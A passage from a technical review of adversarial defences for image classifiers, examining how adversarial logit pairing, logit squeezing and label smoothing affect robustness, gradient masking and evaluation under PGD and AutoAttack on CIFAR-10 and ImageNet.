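$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(\ell - \tilde{\ell})^2, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \ell} = \ell - \tilde{\ell}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \tilde{\ell}} = \tilde{\ell} - \ell$$

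Training moves each logit in the direction opposite to its derivative, so the two logits move towards each other. Summers and Dinneen assume that the attack lowers the logit of the correct class and raises the others. That holds for the earlier photograph of a cat, whose clean logits are (4, 1, 0) and adversarial logits (1, 3, 0), apart from the airplane logit, which doesn't change. The derivatives of the pairing penalty and of the cross-entropy loss are:

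| Derivative with respect to | Loss | Cat | Dog | Airplane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial logits | Pairing | −3 | 2 | 0 |
| Adversarial logits | Cross-entropy | −0.89 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| Clean logits | Pairing | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| Clean logits | Cross-entropy | −0.06 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

On the adversarial copy, both losses raise the cat logit and lower the dog logit, so pairing repeats what adversarial training already does. On the clean image, pairing opposes adversarial training by lowering the cat logit and raising the dog logit, which makes the model less confident. Since the adversarial training loss is usually about ten times the pairing loss, Summers and Dinneen argue that pairing contributes mainly through its effect on the clean logits, and that it works much like squeezing or label smoothing. The argument is weaker for clean-only ALP, where only the pairing term acts on the adversarial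 logits.

They reach the same conclusion by giving all the logits a common scale factor γ. The penalty becomes ½(γℓ − γℓ̃)², and its derivative with respect to γ is γ(ℓ − ℓ̃)². This has the same sign as γ whenever the two logits differ, so minimizing the penalty moves γ towards zero. The cross-entropy loss counteracts this, because reducing it requires a gap between the correct class's logit and the others.

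Summers and Dinneen adversarially trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with and without pairing. The variance of the logits on clean test images was 8.31 without pairing and 4.02 with ALP, so a typical logit was about 30% closer to the average. Adding logit squeezing to adversarial training without pairing recovered, at the best strength, slightly more than half of ALP's improvement under a ten-step PGD attack. When they added squeezing to ALP, accuracy fell at every strength they tried. This suggests that pairing and squeezing work in related ways, since otherwise some of their benefits should have added up.

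The amounts involved are small. ALP's lead over adversarial training was three to four points in these experiments, so squeezing accounted for about two.

The squared distance can also be expanded to separate the two effects:

$$\lVert a - b \rVert^2 = \lVert a \rVert^2 - 2\,a \cdot b + \lVert b \rVert^2$$

Here a and b are the logits of the clean and adversarial images. For the cat, this is 17 − 14 + 10 = 13. The two squared norms are squeezing penalties, and only the middle term rewards similarity. Summers and Dinneen gave the norms a weight of their own and replaced the middle term with the cross-entropy between the two sets of output probabilities. Accuracy under the ten-step attack rose 1.9 points above ALP's. They also combined this loss with mild label smoothing and mixup, and tested the result against longer and gradient-free attacks:

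| Training on CIFAR-10 | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 45.3% | 45.2% | 45.4% |
| ALP | 48.5% | 48.3% | 46.1% |
| Combined logit penalties | 51.0% | 51.1% | 47.9% |

ALP's lead was 3.1 points after 1,000 steps of PGD and 0.7 points under SPSA. Summers and Dinneen inferred that ALP and their own method probably mask gradients to some extent, which even 1,000 steps do not reveal, but they still saw a real gain. The SPSA result hardly supports a real gain for ALP. They ran SPSA on 1,000 images, so 0.7 points is seven images, and the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points if the two models' errors are independent.

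### Why smaller logits alone protect nothing

Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues, who wrote *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, started from an estimate of the smallest perturbation that fools a model. Suppose each logit changes linearly with the pixels. To make class j overtake the true class y, an attacker has to close the gap between their logits. The most efficient way is to move every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction narrows the gap. The gap then shrinks by the budget times the sum of the absolute gradient differences over all pixels (the L1 norm), so the attack succeeds once the budget exceeds

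$$\epsilon_L = \frac{z_y - z_j}{\lVert \nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_j \rVert_1}$$

If the logit gap is 3 and the L1 norm of its gradient is 60, with pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, the attack needs a budget of 0.05, or 12.75/255. On this estimate, a model can become more robust by widening the gap, by having smaller gradients, or by having gradients that point the same way for both classes, so that an attacker cannot lower one logit without lowering the other.

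Shafahi and colleagues compared the estimate with the accuracy that networks kept under a one-step attack:

| Network | Budget | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 0.3 | 0.0% | 7.1% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.3 | 56.7% | 95.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8/255 | 0.0% | 13.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 8/255 | 55.0% | 56.2% |

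They considered the estimate fairly accurate on CIFAR-10 and a good approximation on MNIST, but it is off by 39 points for the adversarially trained MNIST network. The close match in the last row is also for a weak attack. The same CIFAR-10 network has 45.8% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD.

The formula still helps show what shrinking the logits does. If a model halves all its logits, their gradients halve as well. In the example, the gap becomes 1.5 and the L1 norm 30, so the smallest fooling perturbation is still 0.05. This conclusion doesn't depend on the linear approximation, because scaling all the logits by the same positive factor never changes a model's answers. The original model and the shrunken one therefore have exactly the same adversarial examples.

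ALP's lower logit variance is therefore not in itself evidence of robustness. A penalty on the logits can only help if training changes the shape of the function so that the gradients shrink more than the gap between the logits does. Shafahi's team found that adversarial training narrows this gap but reduces the gradients much more. They asked whether penalising the logits directly would do the same.

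On MNIST, it did not do so alone. With label smoothing, the gap narrowed enough to cancel the benefit of the smaller gradients, and estimated robustness fell slightly. When the team also trained on images with Gaussian noise, the gradient difference dropped sharply, and with squeezing the gap widened too. Accuracy under 40 steps of PGD followed the same pattern:

| Training on MNIST | Clean accuracy | PGD, 40 steps |
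|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing 0.2, no noise | 99.4% | 0.0% |
| Noise 0.5 only | 99.1% | 11.2% |
| Label smoothing 0.2 and noise 0.5 | 99.2% | 76.8% |
| Squeezing 0.5 and noise 0.5 | 99.2% | 72.4% |
| Adversarial training | 98.8% | 93.2% |

But the estimate uses gradients at the clean image. If the gradients are small there and grow a short distance away, the estimate is high even though adversarial examples exist within the budget. This happens when a model masks its gradients. The squeezing result is also suspicious because it is so close to the MNIST squeezing model's score under a short attack, a score that Mosbach and colleagues later reduced to 5.0%.

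### How small logits misdirect an attack

Although shrinking the logits leaves a model's adversarial examples where they were, it can make them harder for PGD to find. PGD follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the image, which is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{j \neq y} p_j \left( \nabla_x z_j - \nabla_x z_y \right) = (1 - p_y)\left( \sum_{j \neq y} w_j \nabla_x z_j - \nabla_x z_y \right), \qquad w_j = \frac{p_j}{1 - p_y}$$

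Each wrong class contributes a direction that raises its logit relative to the true class's logit, weighted by its probability. The weights w_j add up to 1 and determine which wrong classes the attack favours. PGD keeps only the sign of the gradient, so the factor 1 − p_y has no effect unless it rounds to zero, which can happen when the logits are very large.

Suppose a classifier has ten classes, and the true class has a logit of 0.5 while the rest have 0. The true class then has a probability of about 0.155 and each of the others about 0.094. All nine weights are 1/9, so the attack pushes the image towards the average of the nine wrong classes. The next table compares two models whose logits differ only by a factor of 20:

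| Logits (true class, nearest rival, each of the other eight) | Probability of true class | Weight on nearest rival | Weight on each other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 99.3% | 94.9% | 0.6% |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0 | 15.1% | 13.8% | 10.8% |

The two models classify every image identically, but PGD takes different steps on them. Suppose brightening one pixel raises the rival's logit by 1, lowers each of the other eight by 0.2 and leaves the true class's logit unchanged. With the large logits, the weighted sum is 0.949 − 0.2 × 0.051, about +0.94, so PGD brightens the pixel. With the small logits, the sum is 0.138 − 0.2 × 0.862, about −0.03, so PGD darkens the pixel, which lowers the rival's logit.

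This derivation doesn't show that attacks on real models fail for this reason. The gradients of the wrong classes may mostly point the same way, or later steps may correct the early ones. The margin loss can test the explanation because it always targets the wrong class with the highest logit, whatever the scale of the logits. If the weights cause the failure, switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss should largely fix the attack.

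Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, examined 19 published CIFAR-10 models, all designed to be robust. Two of them had logits unusually close to zero and were never more than 51% confident. The team attacked them with Auto-PGD, a version of PGD by Croce and Hein that sets its own step sizes:

| Model | Cross-entropy | Margin | Best attack |
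|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Rinard | 52.3% | 47.8% | 7.5% |
| Pang and colleagues | 61.6% | 55.4% | 54.5% |

The second model fits the derivation well, since the margin loss did nearly as well as the best attack. On the first model, it helped by only 4.5 points. Schwinn and colleagues then kept the cross-entropy loss but rescaled the logits to a fixed range before the softmax, and accuracy on the first model fell from 52.3% to 18.3%. Rescaling doesn't change the model's answers, so the whole 34-point drop comes from a better attack. They explained it differently, arguing that when all the probabilities are similar, the loss barely changes from one step to the next, which makes progress hard. The rescaling also divides by the largest logit, which depends on the image, so it may have changed the gradient in other ways.

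Label smoothing is an even more direct test, because it sets the size of the logits. At a smoothing factor of 0.9 with ten classes, the target probabilities are 0.19 for the true class and 0.09 for each of the others, so the ideal gap between their logits is ln(0.19/0.09), or about 0.75. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, measured logits between about −0.08 and 0.7 on such a network, compared with −5 to 15 after ordinary training. With logits this close together, the cross-entropy gradient must weight the nine wrong classes almost equally. Twenty steps of PGD left 74.8% accuracy with the cross-entropy loss and 74.1% with the margin loss, so targeting the strongest wrong class made almost no difference. But an attack that chose its starting points to make the model's outputs as varied as possible lowered accuracy to 0.15%.

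In *Imbalanced Gradients*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) suggested why the margin loss can also fail. The gradient of this loss has two parts, one that raises the highest wrong logit and one that lowers the true logit. If the two push a pixel in opposite directions and one is much larger, the attack moves in the direction of the larger, even when the smaller would have led to an adversarial example. In their toy example, decreasing the input raises both logits, but the wrong one ends up higher. The attack should therefore decrease the input, but the margin loss makes it increase the input to lower the true logit.

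They measured this on four CIFAR-10 defences with strongly imbalanced gradients. PGD did better when it only raised the highest wrong logit than when it used the full margin. PGD on cross-entropy did about as well as PGD that only lowered the true logit. The derivation predicts the second result if the gradients of the wrong classes largely cancel in the average, because the cross-entropy gradient then mostly just lowers the true logit. But it can't explain why the margin loss failed. On one of the defences, adversarial interpolation, the margin and cross-entropy attacks each left about 73% accuracy. The team's own attack, which works on the two parts of the margin separately before combining them, left 45.1%.

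Small logits are therefore one way to weaken a cross-entropy attack, and how much the weights matter varies from model to model. Neither Schwinn's team nor Ma's attacked a model trained with CLP, squeezing or ALP, so it is still unknown how much of the masking in those models comes from the weights.

### What the loss-surface plots show

A loss-surface plot gives a picture of the terrain that PGD has to climb. Researchers choose two directions in pixel space, r₁ and r₂, alter one image by different amounts along each, and plot the loss as a height:

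$$h(a, b) = L(\theta,\; x + a\,r_1 + b\,r_2,\; y)$$

Engstrom and colleagues used the sign of the gradient at the original image for r₁ and a random pattern of +1s and −1s for r₂. In these plots, the released ALP model sometimes looked "bumpier" than an ordinary network. Mosbach and colleagues used two random patterns and plotted the surfaces around the first eight test images. The next table lists their observations beside the same models' accuracy under PGD. Both ALP models are the clean-only kind.

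| Model | Surface in the plots | Short attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLP, MNIST | Many local maxima | 62.4% | 4.1% |
| Squeezing, CIFAR-10 | Local maxima around some images | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| ALP, CIFAR-10 | No clear obstacle | 23.6% | 10.7% |
| ALP, MNIST | Local maximum at the original image | 96.0% | 88.9% |

A local maximum in the loss surface can stop an attack that takes small steps. The plots for the CLP and squeezing models are consistent with the attack results, because the models with rugged surfaces also lose a lot of accuracy when PGD uses more restarts and larger steps.

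The ALP model on MNIST is the exception. Its loss surface has a peak exactly where the attack begins, a typical sign of gradient masking, but the model kept 88.9% accuracy after 10,000 restarts. This may be because the height of the surface matters more than its shape. If the loss is low everywhere around a small peak, the attack has no higher point to miss. Alternatively, the model may have more adversarial examples that PGD hasn't found. Mosbach's team left open whether ALP's gains reflect robustness or only a distorted surface.

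A smooth plot can mislead in the opposite direction. Shafahi and colleagues plotted the loss surface of a CIFAR-10 model trained with logit squeezing around eight images, and it didn't look convoluted. In a second set of plots, the loss changed a lot along the sign of the gradient and hardly at all along a random direction. They took this as evidence against gradient masking.

Random directions look flat on almost any image classifier, though. A small step along the sign of the input gradient raises the loss in proportion to the gradient's L1 norm, while a step of the same size along a random pattern of +1s and −1s typically changes the loss in proportion to the gradient's Euclidean norm. If all the gradient's entries are about the same size, the first change is larger by a factor of √d, where d is the number of pixel values. On CIFAR-10, d is 3,072 and the factor is about 55. A plane through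 two random directions will usually miss a steep slope nearby, and it leaves out the other 3,070 dimensions, where a bump or an adversarial example could lie. A plane that includes the gradient direction helps only near the starting point, because the gradient there may not lead to the adversarial examples.

Eight images are also too few to support a claim about a whole test set. If one image in ten had a rugged surface, there would be a 43% chance that none of the eight did. Plots can help in choosing changes to an attack, such as larger steps if the surface has narrow peaks, but testing whether the model is robust requires running the stronger attack.

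### Squeezing and label smoothing as replacements for adversarial training

The subtitle of *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* asks whether these methods can replace adversarial training, and its CIFAR-10 results seemed to favour them. The team used much stronger penalties than Kannan and colleagues had, along with Gaussian noise, and trained wide ResNets. All the attacks in the next table took 20 steps within a budget of 8/255:

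| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | PGD on cross-entropy | PGD on margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squeezing 10, noise 30/255 | 90.5% | 52.3% | 49.7% |
| Label smoothing 0.95, noise 30/255 | 90.7% | 53.9% | 40.7% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.3% | 45.8% | 46.9% |

The abstract's claim of "often exceeding" adversarial training rests on figures like these, which the team summarised as about 50% against about 47% for adversarial training. The squeezing model also took less computation to train. It needed 160,000 updates, while the adversarially trained model took 80,000 updates with seven attack steps each, which the team counted as equivalent to 640,000. The label-smoothing row is a reason for caution, because switching from cross-entropy to the margin lowered that model's score by 13 points and put it behind adversarial training.

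The strongest attack that Shafahi and colleagues ran was PGD on the margin loss with up to 1,000 steps. The squeezing model's accuracy fell as the attack grew longer:

| Steps | Accuracy of the squeezing model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 49.7% |
| 40 | 45.3% |
| 100 | 42.4% |
| 400 | 41.6% |
| 1,000 | 40.9% |

They acknowledged that their model was less robust than the adversarially trained one under such attacks, but still recommended it for its clean accuracy, training speed and results against one-step and transferred attacks. The restart test, which had levelled off at 49.9%, used the cross-entropy loss. They reported no gradient-free attack, and no attack that combined long runs, restarts and the margin loss. The 40.9% is therefore a loose upper bound.

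*Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (Goibert, 2019) made a similar claim for label smoothing and several variants on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Goibert tested them with a one-step attack, an iterative one, and the DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner attacks, which search for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer. All four attacks rely on the model's gradients.

Later tests of label smoothing found that much of its apparent robustness disappeared under better attacks:

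| Study | Model | Weaker attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summers and Dinneen | Smoothing, CIFAR-10 | 41.7% (PGD, 10 steps) | 7.2% (PGD, 1,000 steps) |
| Summers and Dinneen | Smoothing, CIFAR-100 | 11.5% (one step) | 0.2% (PGD, 20 steps) |
| Fu and colleagues | Smoothing, CIFAR-10 | 74.8% (PGD, 20 steps) | 0.15% (varied starting points) |
| Ma and colleagues | Smoothing, CIFAR-10 | 10.9% (PGD) | 0.0% (their own attack) |

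In tests by Fu and colleagues, PGD was weaker with more, smaller steps. Ten steps of 1.6/255 left 64.0% accuracy, while 20 steps of half that size left 74.8%. On two adversarially trained networks, the same change shifted accuracy by about one percentage point. Larger steps evidently helped the attack get past misleading gradients near the original image. Auto-PGD, which begins with large steps, reduced the smoothed model's accuracy to 6.9% while still using cross-entropy.

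Transferred attacks also revealed the masking. Fu and colleagues made adversarial examples on an ordinary network and tested them on the smoothed one, which classified only 8.2% of them correctly. The transferred examples lowered its accuracy far more than PGD did, even though PGD had full access to the smoothed network's weights and the transfer attack had none. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues classified 85.2% of the transferred images correctly.

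Summers and Dinneen had reported the opposite, that label smoothing was a good black-box defence. Their smoothed network kept 66.7% accuracy on adversarial examples made with an ordinary network. But these transferred attacks were fairly weak, since even a second ordinary network kept 26.8%. The two studies also used different architectures and smoothing strengths, and neither team repeated the other's test. A defender can't count on 66.7%, because attacks made with a different substitute network may leave accuracy lower.

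None of these retests added Gaussian noise during training, which Shafahi's team considered essential. The retests therefore refute the claim that label smoothing alone makes a model robust, but they are weaker evidence about smoothing or squeezing combined with noise. The closest evidence on that combination is the CIFAR-10 squeezing model of Mosbach and colleagues, though it is an imperfect match because it used a weaker penalty and less noise, and faced an attacker with twice the budget.

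Adding label smoothing to adversarial training can also inflate measured robustness. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) notes that leading adversarial training methods had adopted stronger smoothing, and demonstrates the danger with a deliberately flawed method, Mask-AT. Mask-AT combines a one-step attack, a larger random start and label smoothing, and the resulting masking makes the model look robust.

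Ma and colleagues measured the effect of label smoothing by adding it, with a factor of 0.5, to standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under PGD rose from 45.3% to 51.2%, a larger gain than ALP had shown in the experiments of Summers and Dinneen. Under the attack Ma and colleagues designed, accuracy was 44.5% with smoothing and 44.7% without it. They advised designers of future defences to avoid label smoothing or check for imbalanced gradients.

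## Later ImageNet training runs and later uses of pairing

ALP's gain on ImageNet looked large partly because the M-PGD baseline was weak. Under the same attack, M-PGD had 3.9% accuracy and ALP had 27.9%. Nine months later, *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018) reported much higher accuracy from adversarial training without a pairing term, at the same budget of 16/255.

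### Adversarial training without pairing

The team, from Johns Hopkins University and Facebook AI Research, needed a strong baseline for testing a new kind of layer that smooths a network's internal feature maps. They trained ResNets only on adversarial images, following Mądry's method. Their training attack took 30 steps of 1/255 towards a random wrong class, while Kannan's team had used ten-step attacks.

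The extra steps did not require an unusual amount of hardware time. Training ResNet-101 took 38 hours on 128 Nvidia V100 GPUs, or about 4,900 GPU-hours. Kannan and colleagues' runs took six days on 53 workers, or about 7,600 GPU-hours if each worker had one GPU, although their P100s were older and slower.

| Model | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| ALP, Inception v3 (original paper) | 27.9% | not reported |
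| Adversarial training, ResNet-101 | 49.7% | not reported |
| Adversarial training, ResNet-152 | 52.5% | 39.2% |
| The same with smoothing layers, ResNet-152 | 55.7% | 42.6% |

Kannan's team had reported 30.2% for ALP on ResNet-101, so plain adversarial training scored about 20 points higher on the same architecture. Xie and colleagues cautioned that they were comparing whole systems, which also differed in implementation. Their ten-step attack was also slightly weaker than the original, because its steps of 1.6/255 could change a pixel by up to 16/255 in total, compared with 20/255 for ten steps of 2/255.

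The 2,000-step result avoids that problem. The adversarially trained ResNet-152 had 39.2% accuracy under 2,000 attack steps, higher than ALP's accuracy under ten. Its accuracy barely changed between 1,000 and 2,000 steps, so more steps would probably have made little difference. The 39.2% is still an upper bound, because the attack targeted only one random wrong class per image. The ten-step attack overstated even this model's accuracy by at least 13 points.

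The team also tested the same ResNet-152 against transferred attacks, using the five best methods from the 2017 NIPS competition with twice the perturbation budget. They counted an image as correct only if the model classified all five altered copies correctly. The model scored 43.1%, while the defence that had won the competition scored 0.04%. The main loss was in accuracy on clean images, which was 62.3%, compared with 78.9% for a ResNet-152 with ordinary training.

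### Why clean images weakened the mixed recipe

The feature denoising experiments changed too many things at once to show why M-PGD had done so badly. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (Xie and Yuille, 2019) tested one of these changes, the share of clean images, while keeping the network, training schedule and 30-step training attack fixed. All the models in the next table are ResNet-152s, attacked with targeted PGD at 16/255. "Half clean" again means the M-PGD mixture.

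| Training images | Normalisation | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | PGD, 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half clean | Shared batch | 78.0% | 56.2% | 35.6% | 20.9% |
| Half clean, with ALP | Shared batch | 73.5% | 48.8% | 34.1% | 23.0% |
| All adversarial | Shared batch | 62.3% | 52.5% | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Half clean | Separate batch | 64.4% | 51.8% | 40.9% | 38.3% |
| Half clean | Group | 67.5% | 52.1% | 41.9% | 39.0% |

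Against a ten-step attack, the half-clean model beats the all-adversarial one by 3.7 points, and its clean accuracy is much higher. An evaluator who saw only those two results would choose the half-clean model, but it trails by 18.3 points against a 2,000-step attack.

Accuracy didn't rise steadily as Xie and Yuille removed clean images from training. Against a 2,000-step attack, it was 20.3% when they kept 80% of the clean images, 15.3% with 60%, 29.1% with 40%, 32.1% with 20% and 39.2% with none. A small reduction in clean images can therefore make a model less robust, although the paper reports one training run for each setting, so some of the variation may be due to chance.

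Xie and Yuille traced the problem to batch normalisation, a type of layer found in Inception v3 and most ResNets. Kurakin and colleagues had recommended it for scaling adversarial training to ImageNet, in the same paper where they recommended mixed batches. During training, the layer subtracts each feature channel's mean over the current batch and divides by the channel's standard deviation. At test time, it uses running averages of the mean and variance from training, because the network may have to classify a single image.

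This works if all the images in a batch produce similar features. In the channels that Xie and Yuille sampled, adversarial images produced larger means and variances than clean ones. Suppose a channel has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on clean images, and a mean of 1 and a variance of 4 on adversarial ones. In a half-and-half batch, the overall mean is 0.5 and the overall variance is 2.75, the average of the two variances plus 0.25 for the gap between the means. The standard deviation is therefore about 1.66, and normalisation produces:

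| Images | Mean after shared normalisation | Standard deviation after shared normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | −0.30 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial | +0.30 | 1.21 |

Neither group ends up with the mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1 that the layer is supposed to produce. The layers that follow must use the same weights for two differently scaled kinds of input.

To test this explanation, Xie and Yuille gave the network separate batch-normalisation layers for clean and adversarial images and shared all the other weights. In another run, they used group normalisation, which computes its statistics from each image alone. Both changes kept the clean images in training without mixing their statistics with those of the adversarial images, and both brought accuracy under a 2,000-step attack to within a point of that from training on adversarial images alone. This is strong evidence that the shared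 statistics caused the accuracy gap on this network.

With separate layers, the network has to use one set or the other at test time, and *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) points out that it is not known whether an incoming image is clean or adversarial. The 38.3% in the table comes from using the adversarial set for every image. With the clean set, the same network's clean accuracy was 79.3%, slightly higher than with ordinary training. Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, measured how this choice affects the robustness of their own CIFAR-10 network. Under 20 steps of PGD, its accuracy was 52.1% with the adversarial set and 2.0% with the clean set, with all other weights the same.

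Xie and Yuille noted that mixed training can work with shared normalisation when the perturbation budget is smaller, such as 8/255, or the dataset is simpler, and cited Mosbach and colleagues' results on Tiny ImageNet. But those results show a milder form of the same problem, since removing the clean images raised accuracy from 9.4% to 16.3%.

The batch-normalisation account also doesn't explain why a mixed model resists ten-step attacks but fails against longer ones. A half-clean model trained against five-step attacks had 41.5% accuracy under ten steps, 17.6% under 20 and 0.2% under 100. With 30-step training, accuracy was still 35.6% under 100 steps. The mixed models may have learned to resist perturbations that resemble those of the training attack, and a longer attack can find others. A network trained only on adversarial images was much less sensitive to attack length, with 35.9% accuracy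 under 2,000 steps even when the training attack had only five.

### What pairing added on ImageNet

Xie and Yuille also trained a ResNet-101 with ALP, using the optimiser, learning-rate schedule and ten-step training attack that Kannan and colleagues had listed. Its accuracy was 38.1% under ten steps of PGD and 2.1% under 2,000 steps. This is the closest available test of the unreleased ImageNet models because, unlike the model that Engstrom's team broke, it used mixed minibatches and one of the two original architectures. The result makes it likely that a longer attack would have reduced the original 30.2% to a few per cent, though it doesn't refute that figure for the original weights.

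They then changed the settings one at a time. Using a different optimiser, learning rate, attack starting point, number of GPUs or network left accuracy against a 2,000-step attack between 0.7% and 3.3%. Lengthening the training attack from 10 steps to 30 raised it to 23.0%. The next table shows this accuracy for models trained against attacks of four different lengths, with and without ALP.

| Steps in training attack | Half clean, shared batch norm | With ALP | Half clean, separate batch norm | With ALP | All adversarial |
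|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 31.2% | 32.9% | 35.9% |
| 10 | 3.2% | 3.3% | 32.8% | 33.9% | 36.8% |
| 20 | 13.6% | 19.2% | 34.1% | 35.8% | 38.2% |
| 30 | 20.9% | 23.0% | 38.3% | 35.3% | 39.2% |

With shared normalisation, ALP gains at most 5.6 points, and almost nothing with the ten-step training attack that Kannan's team used. With separate normalisation, it gains one or two points when the training attack is short and loses three when the attack has 30 steps. In every row, leaving out the clean images works better than ALP. Pairing therefore recovers part of what mixed batches lose, much as it did on Tiny ImageNet, and offers no clear benefit once the normalisation problem is fixed.

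The training attacks of 5, 10 and 20 steps could all move a pixel by 20/255 in total, because the team made the steps smaller as it added more of them. The half-clean model's accuracy still rose from 0.0% to 13.6%, so taking more, smaller steps helped.

These runs explain why M-PGD was a poor training method on ImageNet, but they don't fully explain its published score. The half-clean model that Xie and Yuille trained against ten-step attacks had 3.2% accuracy under 2,000 steps, close to Kannan's 3.9%. But Kannan's figure came from attacks of at most ten steps, and under ten steps the new model scored 56.6%. Some other difference, such as the optimiser, the network or the set of attacks, must have made the original baseline more than 50 points weaker, but nobody has identified it. Xie and Yuille could not reproduce the original set of attacks because its description was too vague, and they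 retrained only ALP, not M-PGD, with the original settings.

### ImageNet accuracy now

Researchers now usually report ImageNet robustness at 4/255 under AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's standard set of attacks. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), the robust models on that track have 26% to 64% accuracy under attack and 50% to 84% accuracy on clean images. One of the strongest, MeanSparse Swin-L, has 62.1% accuracy under attack and 78.8% on clean images, where it is about as accurate as the ordinarily trained ResNet-152 from 2018.

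Some of these figures come from small samples. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses four ImageNet models trained at 4/255 against three-step PGD, whose accuracies were measured on the same 1,000 validation images. At accuracies near 60%, the standard error for 1,000 images is about 1.5 points, so small differences between leading models may mean little.

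A score of about 62% at 4/255 can't be ranked against 39.2% at 16/255, because the larger budget allows every perturbation the smaller one does and more. If the smallest change that fools a model on some photograph is 9/255, the model counts as correct on that photograph at 4/255 and wrong at 16/255. A model's true robust accuracy can therefore only stay the same or fall as the budget grows. The newer model's robust accuracy at 16/255 is at most about 62%, but its score at 4/255 gives no lower bound.

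The attacks' goals also differ. AutoAttack succeeds with any wrong answer, while Xie and colleagues' attack aimed at one random class per image. The older figure therefore comes from an attack with a larger budget but a harder goal. Showing which model is more robust would require running the same attack at the same budget on both.

### Pairing losses under AutoAttack

The best evidence on pairing under strong attacks comes from CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The most widely used pairing loss there is TRADES, from 2019:

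$$L(\theta, x, y) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(p(x)\,\Vert\,p(\tilde{x})\right)$$

Here p(x) and p(x̃) are the model's output probabilities on the clean image and its adversarial copy, and β is the weight of the penalty. This is the clean-only form of ALP that Engstrom's team criticised, with the KL divergence in place of the squared difference between logits. Waseda and colleagues trained several such losses on two architectures and attacked them with AutoAttack:

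| Training on CIFAR-10 | Term that pairs clean and adversarial images | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | WideResNet, clean | WideResNet, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | None | 83.8% | 42.4% | 86.1% | 46.3% |
| TRADES | KL divergence between output probabilities | 81.3% | 48.5% | 84.3% | 51.8% |
| LBGAT | Squared difference from a second network's outputs | 85.0% | 48.9% | 88.2% | 52.6% |
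| Simple feature pairing | Cosine distance between internal features | 82.9% | 46.5% | 86.3% | 41.2% |
| Modified feature pairing | The same, in one direction, with separate batch norm | 85.5% | 49.3% | 88.3% | 48.0% |

TRADES beats adversarial training by 6.1 points on ResNet-18 and 5.5 on the larger WideResNet. On 10,000 test images the standard error of each difference is about 0.7 points, so test-set chance can't explain either lead. The lead can't be credited to the pairing term alone, because TRADES also moves the classification loss to clean images and generates its training examples by maximising the KL divergence instead of the classification loss. The baseline also varies between teams. Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, measured 44.6% for adversarial training on ResNet-18 and 48.8% for TRADES,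 a lead of 4.2 points.

Losses of this kind should be compared with adversarial training, where the classification loss itself uses the altered images. Deleting the term is not a useful test, because TRADES with β set to zero is ordinary training on clean images, which gives no robustness. Sriramanan's team measured 0.0% accuracy under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 trained that way.

The same applies to the team's own method, guided adversarial training. According to its published algorithm, it adds a penalty to the classification loss on clean images:

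$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda \left\lVert p(x) - p(\tilde{x}) \right\rVert_2^2$$

The penalty has the same form as ALP's but compares probabilities instead of logits, so it can't exceed 2. For the cat with clean logits (4, 1, 0) and adversarial logits (1, 3, 0), it is 1.31, while ALP's is 13. On ResNet-18, the team started with a penalty weight of 10 and quadrupled it late in training. The method takes a single attack step per training image, and the attack is also designed to increase the squared difference between the probabilities.

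On ResNet-18, guided training reached 47.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, 2.7 points more than multi-step adversarial training. Its lead had been 6.1 points under PGD, even with 500 steps. The lead of TRADES shrank less, from 5.2 points to 4.2.

Sriramanan and colleagues also varied the weight. Robustness rose until the weight reached 10 and then levelled off or fell, while clean accuracy declined. But the training attack also uses the weight, so part of the improvement may come from better training examples rather than the penalty.

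LBGAT is the closest of these methods to ALP's squared difference. It trains a second network to classify clean images, and trains the robust network to match that network's clean-image outputs when given the adversarial copies. In the form that Waseda and colleagues give, the robust network has no classification loss and learns only through the pairing term. Its 48.9% and 52.6% accuracy under AutoAttack shows that a squared difference between outputs can produce robustness that survives strong attacks, at least on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

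### Pulling in one direction

Part of ALP's penalty pulls the clean logits towards the adversarial ones, which lowers the model's confidence on unaltered images. Waseda and colleagues argue that this pull "corrupts" the clean features and conflicts with classification. They removed it with a stop-gradient, which treats the clean features as a constant when computing the penalty's gradient, so minimising the penalty changes only the adversarial features.

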